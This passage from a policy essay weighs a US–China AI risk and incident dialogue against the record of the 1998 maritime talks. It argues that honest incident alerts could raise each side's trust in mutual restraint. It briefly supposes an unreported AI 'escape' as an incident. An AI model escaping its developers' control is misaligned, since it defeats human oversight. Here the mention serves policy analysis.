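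The US–China record is less encouraging. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular, narrow meetings, modelled partly on the military maritime talks the two countries set up in 1998. Those talks have lasted, though Beijing cancelled meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024. In 28 years they have not led to any limit on either navy, because neither side wanted one and regular contact did not change that.

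Contact could matter more for AI if governments come to fear the technology but doubt each other. In the version of the training game where restraint is worthwhile only if both sides practise it, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to do the same. A few years of honest alerts might raise that estimate from 20% to 30%, enough to change its decision. The channel could also do harm. If Beijing learned from a newspaper about an escape that Washington should have reported, it would have more reason to expect Washington to cheat on a limit.
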